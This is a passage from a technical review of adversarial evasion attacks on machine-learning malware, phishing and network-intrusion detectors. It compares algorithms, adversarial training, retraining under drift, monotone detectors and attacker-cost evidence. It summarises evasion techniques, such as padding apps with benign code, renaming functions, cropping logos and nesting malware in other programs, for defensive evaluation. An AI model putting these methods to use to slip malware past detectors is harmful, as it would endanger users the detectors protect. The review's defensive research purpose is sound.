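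In *One Detector Fits All*, Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues (2025) trained a single decision tree, a random forest and boosted trees on 3,190 malicious and 3,368 legitimate packages. The features are counts of things such as calls to security-related functions and signs of disguised code. The attack uses the detector's score to choose changes to a package's source code that don't affect what the package does, such as encoding text, renaming functions or adding useless code. The table gives average detection rates over five splits of the data, at a 1% false positive rate.

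| Detector | Without attack | Under attack | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single tree | 69.1% | 4.6% | 93% |
| Random forest | 90.5% | 12.1% | 87% |
| Boosted trees | 95.3% | 24.3% | 74% |
| Boosted trees, adversarially trained | 95.6% | 86.8% | 9% |

Both ensembles lost a smaller share of their detections than the single tree, so their advantage doesn't come only from detecting more malware before the attack. But "resilience" overstates the performance of a detector that misses three quarters of the altered packages. The single tree may also have been at a disadvantage because a tree has few leaves and so gives few distinct scores, which makes it hard to set a threshold at exactly 1% false positives.

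Adversarial training improved detection under attack much more than the choice of algorithm did. It raised the boosted trees' detection rate by 62.5 percentage points, whereas replacing the single tree with boosted trees raised the rate by 19.7. Montaruli and colleagues ran the attack again on the retrained model, so the result doesn't come from testing on altered packages that were in its training data. However, the attack used the same kinds of change as the training, and a new kind might evade detection much more often.

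Montaruli and colleagues also tested how adversarial training affects detection of real packages, using 122,398 releases uploaded over 80 days to PyPI, the main Python repository. At the same threshold setting, the ordinary model found 242 malicious releases and the adversarially trained one found 246. This small gain calls for caution, because they trained ten models with different amounts of altered data and picked the one that did best on these same releases. Of the other nine, eight found 1% to 9% fewer malicious releases than the ordinary model, and the one trained on all the altered packages found 40% fewer.

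A later set of 91,949 releases gave a fairer test because it was not used in making the choice. The adversarially trained model found 153 of the 216 malicious releases, and the ordinary model found 147. Adversarial training with the right amount of altered data therefore seems to reduce ordinary detection little, if at all, but too much altered data can reduce it substantially.

Other evidence on ensembles is less favourable. Zhang, Liu and Dong (2024), in *CARE*, tested 12 detectors, including ensembles of trees, of neural networks, and of both, against 15 attacks. Their five datasets covered network intrusions, Windows malware, encrypted malware traffic and Twitter spam. They found that combining models didn't guarantee more robustness against attackers who adapt to the defence, for instance by combining several attack methods. They also proposed their own form of adversarial training for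 this problem, so they had some interest in showing that existing ensembles fall short.

These findings are compatible because ensembles can resist attacks better than single models in most tests and still fail in some, particularly against an attacker who targets the whole ensemble. One plausible reason for their usual advantage is that they spread the decision over more features, as a linear model with even weights does. But if many trees in an ensemble rely on the same easily changed feature, an attacker can shift all their outputs by changing that feature.

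### Linear and non-linear models on Android

Abaid, Kaafar and Jha (2017), in *Quantifying the impact of adversarial evasion attacks*, made an early comparison of linear and non-linear classifiers for Android malware. They varied how much the attacker knew about the classifier and changed only a few features of each malicious app. Better-informed attackers reduced the detection rate of the two linear models, a support vector machine and logistic regression, from 100% to 0%. An attacker with no knowledge of the classifier reduced it to 12%. The non-linear models, a random forest and a neural network, were more resilient.

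The result for linear models is convincing, and the uninformed attacker's success suggests that keeping the models secret would have helped very little. The advantage of the non-linear models is harder to interpret, since it may only mean that the attacks on them used a poor search method.

Two other results make it unsafe to assume that a non-linear boundary is harder to cross. On handwritten digits, Kantchelian and colleagues' exact solver needed smaller changes to fool tree ensembles than to fool linear models. On Android, the σ-binary attack evaded an undefended neural network every time. Neither result shows how Abaid and colleagues' forest or network would have performed against a stronger attack.

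### Two opposite results in network intrusion detection

Two studies from 2026 disagree completely about tree ensembles in network intrusion detection. Both classify flows, which summarize the traffic between two computers by features such as its duration and the number and size of its packets.

Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, trained two tree ensembles and two neural networks on a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017, a widely used collection of recorded traffic. The attacker could change 42 of each flow's 82 features, mainly the size, number and timing of the packets the attacking computer sends, but not the victim's replies or the protocol's control flags. Zaro set every model to a 1% false positive rate and averaged the results over five runs. The table gives each model's lowest detection rate under any attack tried on it, excluding the exact search.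 At a budget of 0.2, the attacker can roughly double a typical feature, and at 0.5 can multiply it by about five.

| Detector | Budgets up to 0.2 | Budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 99.7% | 99.3% |
| Boosted trees | 99.7% | 99.2% |
| Convolutional network | 90.9% | 18.7% |
| Transformer | 94.6% | 66.7% |

Raj, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, found the reverse on 1.2 million flows from internet-connected devices. Their random forest classified 99.98% of flows correctly before the attack and 26.8% after the smallest change they tried, 0.01 standard deviations per feature. Their main neural network fell only from 99.1% to 95.5%. They recommend this kind of network for real deployments and argue that trees are brittle because a tiny change can push a sample across one of their thresholds.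 (They call the network convolutional, but it consists of six ordinary fully connected layers.)

A weak attack on the trees can't explain the disagreement. Zaro used an exact search like Kantchelian's on up to 200 flows per type of attack in each run. For at least 99.8% of these flows, the search proved that no permitted change within a budget of 0.2 would evade the forest. Raj and colleagues tested their forest only on flows altered to fool their neural network. This indirect attack still broke the forest, and a direct one could only have done more damage.

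The features are a more likely cause. Raj and colleagues' 30 features include the flow's identification number, its ports and the time of recording, and their attack could change all of them. Recording time can reveal whether a flow is an attack in a laboratory dataset, because researchers usually run each attack in its own session and a forest can learn when those sessions took place. If the recording times had a standard deviation of one day, a change of 0.01 would be about 14 minutes, which could move many flows out of their session. A real attacker can't alter the time a sensor records. Zaro removed identifiers, ports and times before training.

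After the attack, the forest scored almost the same as a model that calls every flow legitimate. Legitimate flows make up 26.9% of the test set, so such a model would have an accuracy of 26.9% and an average F1 score of 0.114. The forest had 26.8% and 0.116. It had probably stopped recognising malicious flows almost entirely, which fits the idea that it relied on a few features that even a very small change could disrupt.

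The neural network's 95.5% is accuracy over 12 classes, so it isn't a detection rate either. Mistaking one kind of scan for another counts as an error, even though the system would still raise an alarm. With a stronger attack at the same budget, the network's accuracy was 85.4%. At ten times that budget, the forest and the networks all scored between 28% and 30%.

Zaro's comparison therefore better shows what a real attacker could do, and it contradicts the general claim that thresholds make trees brittle. A threshold helps the attacker only if it applies to a feature the attacker can change and lies close enough to the sample's value. Zaro suggests that the trees may have relied largely on the 40 protected features but didn't test this. Training the same models on only the 42 changeable features would be a simple test.

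An older result supports that explanation. Apruzzese and colleagues evaded botnet detectors that used a random forest, a neural network and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a flow from the most similar training examples. The forest lost about two thirds of its detections, as did the other two, and the features that the attacker left unchanged carried too little information to protect any of them.

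The ranking of Zaro's two neural networks also depends on how realistic the attack is. Between 74% and 93% of the altered flows broke simple arithmetic rules, such as that bytes per second must equal total bytes divided by duration. When Zaro repaired these flows during the attack, the convolutional network's worst result rose to 94.3% and the transformer's fell to 93.2%, which reversed their ranking. The tree ensembles stayed at about 99.8%. The difference between trees and neural networks is therefore much more reliable than the difference between the two networks.

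Zaro found the random forest and the boosted trees equally robust to altered versions of known attacks. But when Zaro left a whole type of attack out of the training data and then tested on it, the forest detected 76.2% of those flows on average and the boosted trees only 40.2%. A buyer who compared only the robustness results would have missed this difference.

### Four algorithms on the same phishing websites

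Phishing detection is a direct way to test whether features matter more than algorithms. In *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection*, Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues (2026) trained logistic regression, a random forest and two kinds of boosted trees on 11,055 websites. Each website is described by 30 features, each coded as suspicious, neutral or legitimate.

The attacker can only make features look more legitimate, and each change carries a penalty. Changing a surface feature, such as the site's certificate, from suspicious to neutral has a penalty of 1, and changing it to legitimate has a penalty of 2. For features that take weeks to build up, such as domain age or traffic, the penalties are 4 and 8. An exact search finds the evasion with the lowest total penalty for each of 300 phishing sites that all four models detect. Because the search is exact, a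 poor attack cannot make one model look better than another.

The median cost of evasion was 2 for all four models, even though their accuracy ranged from 92.7% to 96.5%. In every model, three low-cost features accounted for more than 80% of the changes. Allagan and colleagues conclude that robustness depends on the cost of changing features, not on the complexity of the model.

A short proof supports this. If at least half of the detected sites can evade a classifier with a single change of the lowest cost, the median cost can't be higher than that. The proof is correct, but it doesn't show that the algorithm is irrelevant, because the share of sites that can evade this way depends on the classifier. A model trained to require several signs of legitimacy might have a much smaller share. The similar results from four ordinary models are stronger evidence.

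A median can also hide differences when costs are small whole numbers. Allagan and colleagues' robustness score shows some of these differences. It is the normalised area under the curve of undefeated sites for budgets up to 18, and the table gives it for four combinations of features and prices.

| Features and prices | Logistic regression | Random forest | Boosted trees (GBDT) | Boosted trees (XGBoost) |
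|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 surface features | 0.049 | 0.042 | 0.046 | 0.044 |
| All 30 features | 0.076 | 0.092 | 0.076 | 0.092 |
| 8 features, mostly expensive | 0.081 | 0.104 | 0.091 | 0.096 |
| Same 8, expensive ones never fully legitimate | 0.086 | 0.247 | 0.231 | 0.251 |

With all 30 features, the choice of algorithm changes the score by only 0.016. For the random forest, changing the features and prices moves the score from 0.042 to 0.247. The eight mostly expensive features bring little improvement at first because they still include the certificate, which is where nearly every cheapest evasion starts. Dropping the other 22 features also lowers the forest's accuracy from 95.0% to 90.0%.

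The algorithm does matter in the last row, where the attacker can't make the expensive features look fully legitimate. There, 17% to 19% of the phishing sites can't evade the tree ensembles at any cost up to 18, while every site can still evade logistic regression. Most of the sites that can't evade the ensembles already have a certificate that looks legitimate, so the attacker can't gain anything by improving it. A linear model adds up its evidence, so enough small improvements elsewhere can outweigh one bad sign, whereas a tree can keep flagging a site until a particular feature changes.

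The time each change takes is an estimate, and doubling the estimates for the surface features doubles the median total time. The dataset is also old, and Allagan and colleagues set each model's threshold at 0.5 instead of equalising the false positive rates. The small differences in the first three rows could easily change with another threshold. The gap between logistic regression and the ensembles in the last row is much larger, but it depends on the assumption that a phishing site won't last long enough to build a good reputation.

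## Resistance over time and after retraining

Malware and legitimate software both change over time (concept drift), so vendors retrain their detectors, often every month. Each retrained model may be easier or harder to evade than the last, so an evaluator has to repeat the attack on every version to measure resistance over time.

### Repeating the attack at each update

*TESSERACT* (2024), a framework for testing malware detectors over time, sets three rules. Every training sample must be older than every test sample, the malicious and legitimate samples in each test period must come from the same dates, and the share of malware must be realistic (about 10% for Android apps). Breaking these rules can make a detector look much better than it is. DREBIN and a neural network with the same features had F1 scores of 0.85 and 0.84 in ordinary cross-validation, which mixes old and new apps. When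 the researchers trained both on apps from 2014 and tested them month by month on apps from the next four years, their average F1 scores were 0.50 and 0.49.

At each update, the evaluator resets the threshold, runs the attack on that month's malware, and records how many files the detector flagged before the attack and how many of those evaded it afterward. The threshold needs resetting because the false-positive rate changes over time. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) reports a test in which boosted trees trained on three months of data classified each later month's data. A threshold set for 0.1% false positives produced 0.35% and 0.62% in two of those months, although the area under the ROC curve never fell below 0.9986. Even with monthly retraining, the false-positive rate reached 0.34% in one month.

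The monthly results can be averaged with the area under time. For a measure P with values P(1) to P(N) in N successive months, it is

AUT = 1/(N − 1) × Σ [P(k) + P(k + 1)]/2, from k = 1 to N − 1

The area is an ordinary average except that the first and last months count half. If P is the attack success rate, a lower area means a more resilient detector. But the area can hide a disastrous month. Over 11 months, the area is 10% for a detector that 10% of altered files evade every month, and also for one that all altered files evade in a single month in the middle and none evade in the other months. *TESSERACT* recommends also computing the area over shorter windows. DREBIN and the neural network scored almost the same over four years, but the network was better in the second year (0.55 against 0.51) and worse in the other three.

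Averages also don't show whether an update has made it easier for an attacker to get particular files past the classifier. The negative flip rate, from *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), is the share of all samples that the old version classified correctly and the new one gets wrong. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2025) uses the term "security regression" for malware that a detector caught before an update but misses afterwards.

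The negative flip rate can also be measured on altered files. Suppose the old version stops 60 of 100 altered files and the new version stops 70. If 8 of the 60 files that the old version stopped now evade detection, the negative flip rate is 8%, even though the average has improved. An attacker who kept the failed files could send them again. In experiments on images, *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) found such flips even after updates that raised average robustness. Testing each new version on an archive of old altered files takes little effort and can reveal these flips, but the evaluator still needs to run new attacks against the new model.

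### Loss from drift and loss from attack

A detector can miss an altered file because the malware is new or because the attack worked. To separate the two, let R₀ be the detection rate at release. In month m, let Nₘ be the number of malicious files, Dₘ the number the detector flags before any alteration, and Eₘ the number of those that the attack then gets past it. Then

- loss from drift = R₀ − Dₘ/Nₘ
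- loss from attack = Eₘ/Nₘ

Subtracting both from R₀ gives the share of malware that the detector still flags under attack, provided the attack never causes the detector to flag a file it had missed.

Suppose a detector flags 90 of 100 malware files at release. A year later it flags 60 of 100, and 30 of those evade it once an attacker alters them. Drift and the attack have each lowered detection by 30 percentage points, leaving 30 files flagged. After the vendor retrains the detector, it flags 85 files before the attack, but 68 of them evade it once altered, leaving 17. A vendor who tested only unaltered malware would consider the update a success because detection rose from 60 files to 85, even though detection under attack fell from 30 to 17.

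*REPLICANT* reports a similar result after following seven kinds of Android detector over three years. The study hardened some of them through 15 rounds of attack and retraining, and compared several ways of updating detectors. The F1 scores below are for unaltered apps, and all figures are areas under time.

| Hardening and updates | F1 | White-box success | Black-box success |
|---|---|---|---|
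| Neither | 0.267 | 99.9% | 93.9% |
| Ordinary monthly retraining | 0.498 | 98.2% | 88.5% |
| Hardened once, no updates | 0.295 | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Hardened once, then ordinary monthly retraining | 0.479 | 19.4% | 20.6% |
| Hardened once, then attacked samples added at each update | 0.490 | 0.6% | 0.8% |

Ordinary retraining restored most of the hardened detectors' performance on new apps but undid part of the hardening. Adding newly attacked samples at each update avoided nearly all of that loss. However, the attackers in this test didn't learn from the updates, so the 0.6% is best read as resistance to an attacker who doesn't adapt. In the paper's separate test of the hardened detectors, the white-box attack succeeded 9.9% of the time, probably because it had trained against those detectors.

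Drift can also make the attack easier. Against detectors that had not been updated, the black-box attack succeeded with 70.0% of malware from the training year, 78.7% from the following year, 89.4% from two years later and 95.4% from three years later. Every detector in the comparison had flagged all these files before the attack. Newer malware probably scores closer to the threshold, so the attacker has less to change. Drift therefore contributes to some of the loss measured under attack.

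### A drift-adaptive detector under two attacks

*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* tests AdvDA, a Windows malware detector designed for retraining with few labels. AdvDA turns each program into an image. At each update, it learns from a fixed set of older programs and 500 labelled programs from the latest month, while a second network trains it to represent both groups similarly. The researchers updated it with each month's data from July to November 2024 and tested each version on data from the following month.

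The researchers used two attacks. PGD requires full knowledge of the model and slightly changes every pixel of the image. MalGuise uses only the detector's score and rewrites function calls in the program. The five defences all retrain AdvDA on altered samples. Three use PGD. One of these alters only the recent programs, and the other two alter both groups, each using a different method for the older group. The researchers trained each of the three with small and large changes. The remaining two defences use MalGuise, one on recent programs and the other on both groups.

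The table gives averages over the five months and false positive rates of 0.5%, 1% and 2%. The attack success rates are for files that every version detected.

| Samples altered in training | Large PGD attack | MalGuise attack | Detection without attack | Hours per update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% | 0.24 |
| Small PGD, recent | 99.9% | 15.0% | 68.4% | 0.71 |
| Small PGD, both (to cause errors) | 75.9% | 13.8% | 66.6% | 0.90 |
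| Small PGD, both (to shift the output) | 86.7% | 11.6% | 69.0% | 1.08 |
| Large PGD, recent | 79.5% | 14.1% | 58.8% | 0.71 |
| Large PGD, both (to cause errors) | 12.1% | 10.2% | 57.5% | 0.90 |
| Large PGD, both (to shift the output) | 15.6% | 14.8% | 60.1% | 1.08 |
| MalGuise, recent | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% | 0.76 |
| MalGuise, both | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% | 18.40 |

Training against one attack gave little or no protection against the other, and it didn't reliably protect against a stronger version of the same attack. Making small changes to both groups cut the success rate of small PGD attacks from 100% to 3.2% or 3.7%, but large PGD attacks still succeeded at least three quarters of the time.

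The detector in the last row, trained on both groups, is the worst choice against MalGuise even though it has the lowest MalGuise success rate. If the success rates held for all the malware each version detects, it would stop only about 30% of altered malware, compared with 61% for the undefended detector and 66% for the one trained on recent MalGuise samples. A vendor who updates once a month could probably spare 18.4 hours of computing, but losing more than half of ordinary detection is a much bigger problem.

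MalGuise's low success against the undefended detector doesn't seem to come from a faulty attack, since it evaded MalConv over 90% of the time in the same researchers' tests. The researchers suggest that AdvDA's image network smooths over small local changes. That would also give the attack's search less feedback to guide it, so a better search might evade the detector more often.

The study shows less about long-term change than its monthly design suggests. Each update starts from the same older programs and discards the previous month's labels, so the five months are more like five repetitions than the history of one product. The legitimate programs have no dates, so the study can't detect drift in false positives.

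### Detectors whose score cannot fall when content is added

In *More Is Never Less*, Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) built MALSETS, an Android detector that attackers can't evade by adding content, no matter how much they add. Such a detector wouldn't need hardening against additions at every update.

Their starting point is that an app's features form a set of text strings, such as the permissions it requests. In a linear detector, if an app's malicious strings contribute +5 and each harmless-looking string contributes −1, adding six harmless strings lowers the score to −1. MALSETS has a text model turn each string s into a list of numbers, from which a small network computes 200 values φⱼ(s), none below zero. For the whole set of strings S, it keeps only the highest value in each position:

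rⱼ(S) = max φⱼ(s) over all strings s in S

The score is a weighted sum of these 200 maxima, with no negative weights. If the attacker adds a set of strings o, then

rⱼ(S ∪ o) = max(rⱼ(S), rⱼ(o)) ≥ rⱼ(S)

Adding to an app cannot lower any of the maxima, so it cannot lower the score. A detector with this property is called monotone. Its certificate is that an app it flags stays flagged however much the attacker adds, but this holds only within one version of the detector. A retrained version could still miss an app that the old one flagged.

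Monotone scores can also raise an attacker's costs. *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (2021) gives the example of a score that can only fall as an account gains followers, so an attacker who wants to use followers to lower the score has to buy more of them.

The drawback of monotonicity is that signs of legitimacy can't lower an app's score. If a legitimate app contains every feature that the detector extracts from a malicious one, it must score at least as high, so the detector can't flag the malware without also flagging the legitimate app. Herzog and colleagues found that this affects 32% of malware when the detector uses only 10,000 selected features, but 3% when it uses every string, as MALSETS does.

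They trained the detectors on apps from 2021 and updated them every month with labels for the 400 apps that each detector classified with the least confidence. From July 2022 to December 2024, they ran five attacks on each month's version, inserting up to 100 pieces of code from legitimate apps. Two attacks chose the code at random. Two others, EvadeDroid and a version of AdvDroidZero, used the detector's score, and the fifth was the fully informed attack from Pierazzi's team. In another test, they replaced the original apps in the retraining data with the altered ones. The table shows six of the detectors.

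| Detector | F1, no attack | Success, random code | Success, full knowledge | F1, altered apps in retraining | Success, altered apps in retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | 0.305 | 66.8% | 100% | 0.000 | 100% |
| Random forest | 0.383 | 78.7% | 100% | 0.075 | 79.6% |
| RAMDA | 0.363 | 12.2% | 64.4% | 0.252 | 36.2% |
| DRMD | 0.436 | 49.2% | 100% | 0.323 | 26.0% |
| MALSETS without the monotone score | 0.481 | 46.9% | 96.5% | 0.367 | 24.5% |
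| MALSETS | 0.384 | 0% | 0% | 0.384 | 0% |

The zeros for MALSETS follow from the proof. Five attacks over 30 months confirm that the software works as designed but add no evidence about attacks of other kinds. For the detectors without a monotone score, 100 pieces of code is a high limit. Across these detectors, code chosen at random succeeded 62.3% of the time, slightly more often than AdvDroidZero's guided search at 61.3%. With lower limits, the attacker's skill might matter more, and the detectors might rank differently.

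Requiring monotonicity lowered MALSETS's F1 score by about a fifth, that of boosted trees by 37%, and that of a neural network by 65%. Gimenez and colleagues prove that any robust detector can be rewritten as a monotone one on suitably processed features, with the same performance. The loss therefore depends on the features, and processing them better could reduce it.

Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how common attacks are. The version without the monotone score is far better when nobody attacks, and once it can learn from altered apps, it comes within 0.017 of MALSETS even when every malicious app is altered. But that assumes the altered apps reach an analyst. When a second attacker kept adding code until the detector was confident enough to leave the app out of the monthly selection, that version's F1 score fell to 0.303. Many products choose samples for retraining with a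 separate drift detector, which this attacker would also have to evade. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (2026) describes cases where attacks that work on the classifier do poorly against the drift detector.

MALSETS scored exactly the same with and without altered apps in the retraining data. This is probably because an attack leaves the app unchanged when it finds no useful addition, so the retraining data were the same too. This test therefore doesn't show that MALSETS resists poisoning. Herzog and colleagues point out that an attacker could add malicious-looking features to legitimate apps. They also leave out attacks that remove or disguise malicious features, such as calling a function by another name.

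### Months with few detections

An attack success rate computed only on malware the detector flagged before the attack becomes unstable when the detector flags very little. Suppose a detector flags 100 malware files in January, of which 20 evade it under attack, and only 2 in February, both of which evade it. The monthly rates are 20% and 100%, and their average is 60%. The February rate is based on only two files, so its 95% Wilson interval runs from 34% to 100%. If the detector flags no malware in March, the rate for that month is undefined.

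Herzog and colleagues met this problem when altered apps entered retraining, because some detectors then caught only a handful of malicious apps a month. They pooled the months instead:

pooled success rate = Σ Eₘ / Σ Dₘ

In the example, this gives 22 out of 102, or 22%. Pooling stops a nearly empty month from dominating the result, but it gives the most weight to the months when the detector worked best. If detection declines over the years, the pooled rate mostly reflects the early versions. Publishing Dₘ and Eₘ for every month lets readers calculate either figure and see when the detector stopped finding malware.

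The two summaries also aren't directly comparable. Herzog and colleagues report that training on altered apps cut the attack success rate by an average of 74.5 percentage points for three detectors, but the rates before that training are areas under time, which average the monthly rates, and the rates after it are pooled. The difference is probably small here, since a pooled rate is unlikely to be far below a monthly average of 96% or more.

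The drift-adaptive study has a milder version of the same problem. If 7 of the 54 files in its smallest monthly set evade, the success rate is 13%, with an interval of 6% to 24%, so a doubling of the rate in one month may be due to chance alone.

### Attackers and defenders that adapt in turn

Retraining on altered files also gives the attacker a reason to look for new changes. Jurečková, Jureček and colleagues (2026) simulate this in rounds in *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models*. In each round, the attacker alters malicious training files until they evade the current detector, and the defender adds the successful ones to the training data and retrains. The rounds end when the attacker finds no new evasive files.

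The experiments tested random forests on three malware families, with 250 malicious and 250 legitimate samples for each. The attack, MAB-Malware, learns from experience which changes to a Windows program work best. The table gives the share of malicious test files that evaded each detector, with the average number of queries per successful evasion in brackets.

| Family | No retraining | One round | Repeated rounds |
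|---|---|---|---|
| Mokes | 95.83% (16) | 6.25% (932) | 0% |
| Strab | 77.36% (31) | 45.28% (80) | 1.89% (3,118) |
| DCRat | 96.00% (16) | 90.00% (60) | 0% |

Repeated rounds clearly helped more than a single one, especially for DCRat. The evidence that attackers needed more queries is much weaker. Jurečková and colleagues report that the average number of queries rose by up to two orders of magnitude, based on the increase from 31 to 3,118 for Strab. But the three evasion rates for Strab match 41, 24 and 1 out of 53 files, so the 3,118 almost certainly comes from one file. Another successful file might have needed 500 queries or 10,000. The average also leaves out failed attacks.

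The reported "near-total immunity" is also less certain than it sounds. The percentages for Mokes are consistent with a test set of 48 malicious files. Even with no evasions among 48 files, the true evasion rate could be as high as 7%. Test sets this small also can't measure a false positive rate of 0.1%. The detectors also faced the same attack in testing as in training.

Finding no new evasive files doesn't reliably show that none exist. For Strab, the attacker found 128, 118, 25, 99 and 1 new files in successive rounds, so a defender who stopped after the third round would have missed the 99 found in the fourth. In *REPLICANT*, the attacker found almost no new evasive samples after five rounds when its training budget stayed fixed. When the budget doubled every five rounds, it continued to find new samples through all 15 rounds.

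Changes that a detector was not hardened against are a more serious threat. *REPLICANT* also hardened detectors using only half of the available code pieces. An attacker limited to that half succeeded 8.7% of the time, compared with 91.3% for one who could use all of them.

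## From a test score to a real attacker's effort

In Jurečková and colleagues' experiments, one round of retraining raised the average number of queries needed to evade a detector from 16 to 932 for one malware family. If the attacker can run a copy of the detector, the extra queries may take only a few minutes of computing. If every query goes to a vendor that blocks suspicious accounts, the attacker may not be able to send 932. Counts of changed features or added bytes are just as hard to convert into time or money, so the conversion requires evidence about how attackers work.

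### How attackers evade a working phishing detector

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues argue that attackers mostly rely on simple tricks and guesswork. They first searched the AI Incident Database, which then held over 1,600 reports of AI failures. The keyword "evasion" returned two results and "adversarial machine learning" returned six.

They then studied a commercial detector that uses several image classifiers to check web pages for signs of phishing, such as a copied logo. In July 2022 it analysed hundreds of thousands of pages and referred 9,174 to human analysts because it could not classify them with confidence. Two of the researchers looked through 4,600 of these until they found 100 that might be deliberate evasion. The rest were unlike anything in the training data, for example because a company had changed its logo.

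The attackers behind the 100 pages used methods that take little effort. They restyled the company's name on 25 pages and cropped the image on 20. The logo was blurry on 23 pages, and 16 left out the company's name. The counts for all the methods add up to 147, so many pages combined two or more. Phishers have used tricks like these against text-recognition software for decades, and none of them requires knowledge of the classifier's internals.

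This is good evidence that simple evasion is common, but weaker evidence that sophisticated evasion is rare. A page that completely fooled the detector would have received a confident "legitimate" score and never reached an analyst, so the sample leaves out the most successful attacks. It is also very hard to tell from a finished page whether its maker guessed or ran an optimiser. When Apruzzese and colleagues presented the paper in 2023, they wrote on their slide about whether real attackers compute gradients, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

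*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes a similar argument about network intrusion detection. Outsiders can't normally query such a system or see its gradients, and traffic features depend on one another, so changing the traffic blindly is the more practical attack. The paper also uses this argument to support its own lightweight defence.

### Queries and working days

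A 2021 contest shows that query counts can be a poor measure of human effort. Contestants had to get ten phishing pages past seven detectors, which returned a probability of phishing, without changing how the pages looked. Four teams got every page past every detector, and the organisers ranked them by the number of queries.

| Place | Queries | First submission | Last submission |
|---|---|---|---|
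| 1 | 320 | Day 31 | Day 42 |
| 2 | 343 | Day 31 | Day 41 |
| 3 | 608 | Day 5 | Day 12 |
| 4 | 9,982 | Day 17 | Day 42 |

The winners needed 47% fewer queries than the third-placed entrant. But they were a team of two who finished on day 42, while the third-placed entrant worked alone and finished on day 12. Apruzzese and colleagues call this an eightfold difference in time, though two people over 42 days is 84 person-days, which is seven times 12. Even that is a rough estimate, because nobody recorded the hours worked and the winners may have done nothing for weeks.

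The scoring rule also shaped the result. Teams could see each other's totals, so the later ones had a reason to spend time saving queries. The fourth team apparently automated its attack, which took thousands of queries but probably little human work. A criminal who faces no penalty for queries would be more likely to work that way. Attackers can use more labour to save queries, or more queries to save labour, so a count of either alone is a poor measure of effort.

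In a malware contest the year before, the winning detector stopped 77% of the altered malware that contestants submitted. But the winning attackers got all their files past every detector, including that one, by hiding each malicious program inside another program. The 77% was an average over contestants of mixed skill, so it did not show how well the detector would do against the best of them.

Researchers seldom collect the data needed to answer such questions. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences published at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave a cost in money, and none counted people's time.

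That omission may matter more than the choice between bytes and queries. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, argued in a public exchange that the harder part of an attack is building a tool that produces varied malware with no common trait for the defender to block. Finding an evasive change, he said, "is not the expensive part." Berlin bet that Sophos would block most published attacks within hours if criminals used them on a large scale, and that the criminals would then have to rewrite their tool.

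### When a robust model is worth its cost

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, turn this kind of reasoning into a break-even calculation. Let A be the accuracy of an ordinary model and z the accuracy that a robust model gives up. A share p of all predictions are attacks. An ordinary error costs cₙ and an error on an attack costs cₐ. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust one makes no more errors on attacks than on other samples. The two models then cost the same when

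cₙ(1 − p)z = cₐp(A − z)

The left side is the cost of the robust model's extra ordinary errors, and the right side is the cost of the attacks it stops. If both kinds of error cost the same, this reduces to z = pA. If a model has 95% accuracy and 1% of its inputs are attacks, a robust replacement is worthwhile only if its accuracy is above 94.05%. Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies should not build a robust model.

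That conclusion depends heavily on the two costs being similar. Solving the equation for other cases, again starting from 95% accuracy, gives the largest loss of accuracy a company should accept.

| Cost of an attack error compared with an ordinary one | 0.1% of predictions are attacks | 1% are attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 0.1 points | 0.95 points |
| 10 times | 0.9 points | 8.7 points |
| 100 times | 8.6 points | 47.7 points |

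Raff and colleagues accept that the costs can differ by orders of magnitude. They give the example of a fraudulent loan, where the money may be unrecoverable, unlike an honest customer's debt. Because plausible inputs could fall anywhere in this table, the model is more useful for identifying which number a company needs to know than for giving a general answer.

Robust training can also take 100 to over 1,000 times as much computation. This is a fixed cost, so whether it is worth paying depends on how many predictions the model will make. Suppose it adds $1 million, each error costs $10, 1% of predictions are attacks, and the robust model loses half a percentage point of accuracy. The robust model then saves 4.5 cents per prediction and pays for itself after about 22 million predictions. A small company might never make that many, but a large antivirus vendor could.

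The share of attacks, p, is usually a guess. Raff and colleagues suggest having experts check a random sample of predictions. If they check 3,000 and find no attacks, p is probably below 0.1%, provided they would have recognised an attack. But p can change. It may be low now because criminals have easier options, such as packing their malware. Raff and colleagues expect attacks on models to become the easiest option eventually if companies strengthen their other defences.

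Instead of robust models, they recommend measures that lower p or shorten the time an attack keeps working. A company can require an account before it answers queries, add hand-written rules, or retrain the model regularly so that old attacks stop working. Regular retraining looks doubtful for malware, since ordinary monthly retraining reduced attack success only slightly in *REPLICANT*.

Raff and colleagues make an exception for antivirus products. Anyone can buy a copy and take it apart, and somebody did this with Cylance, which used machine learning. Text taken from its list of trusted programs made malicious files look legitimate. Raff and colleagues consider robust learning one of the few workable remedies in that case. Their argument is much stronger for a bank's fraud model, which outsiders never see, than for a detector installed on customers' computers.

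### What worst-case tests can reveal

The main reply to both papers is that a test can expose a weakness before criminals find it, whatever method they would use. Nasr and colleagues point out that an attacker without gradients could try random changes and keep the best. The gradient mostly saves time by pointing to the bytes that matter. In their attack on Magika, trying more candidates at each step helped at first and then made little difference. If a gradient attack succeeds with 13 changed bytes, a 13-byte evasion exists, and a patient attacker might find it by trial and error. The byte count doesn't measure how much longer that would take.

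The Cylance case supports this reply. Researchers had shown in 2005 that adding "good words" to spam could get it past filters, and Cylance's product had the same weakness. Anyone who had tested the product this way would probably have found the problem.

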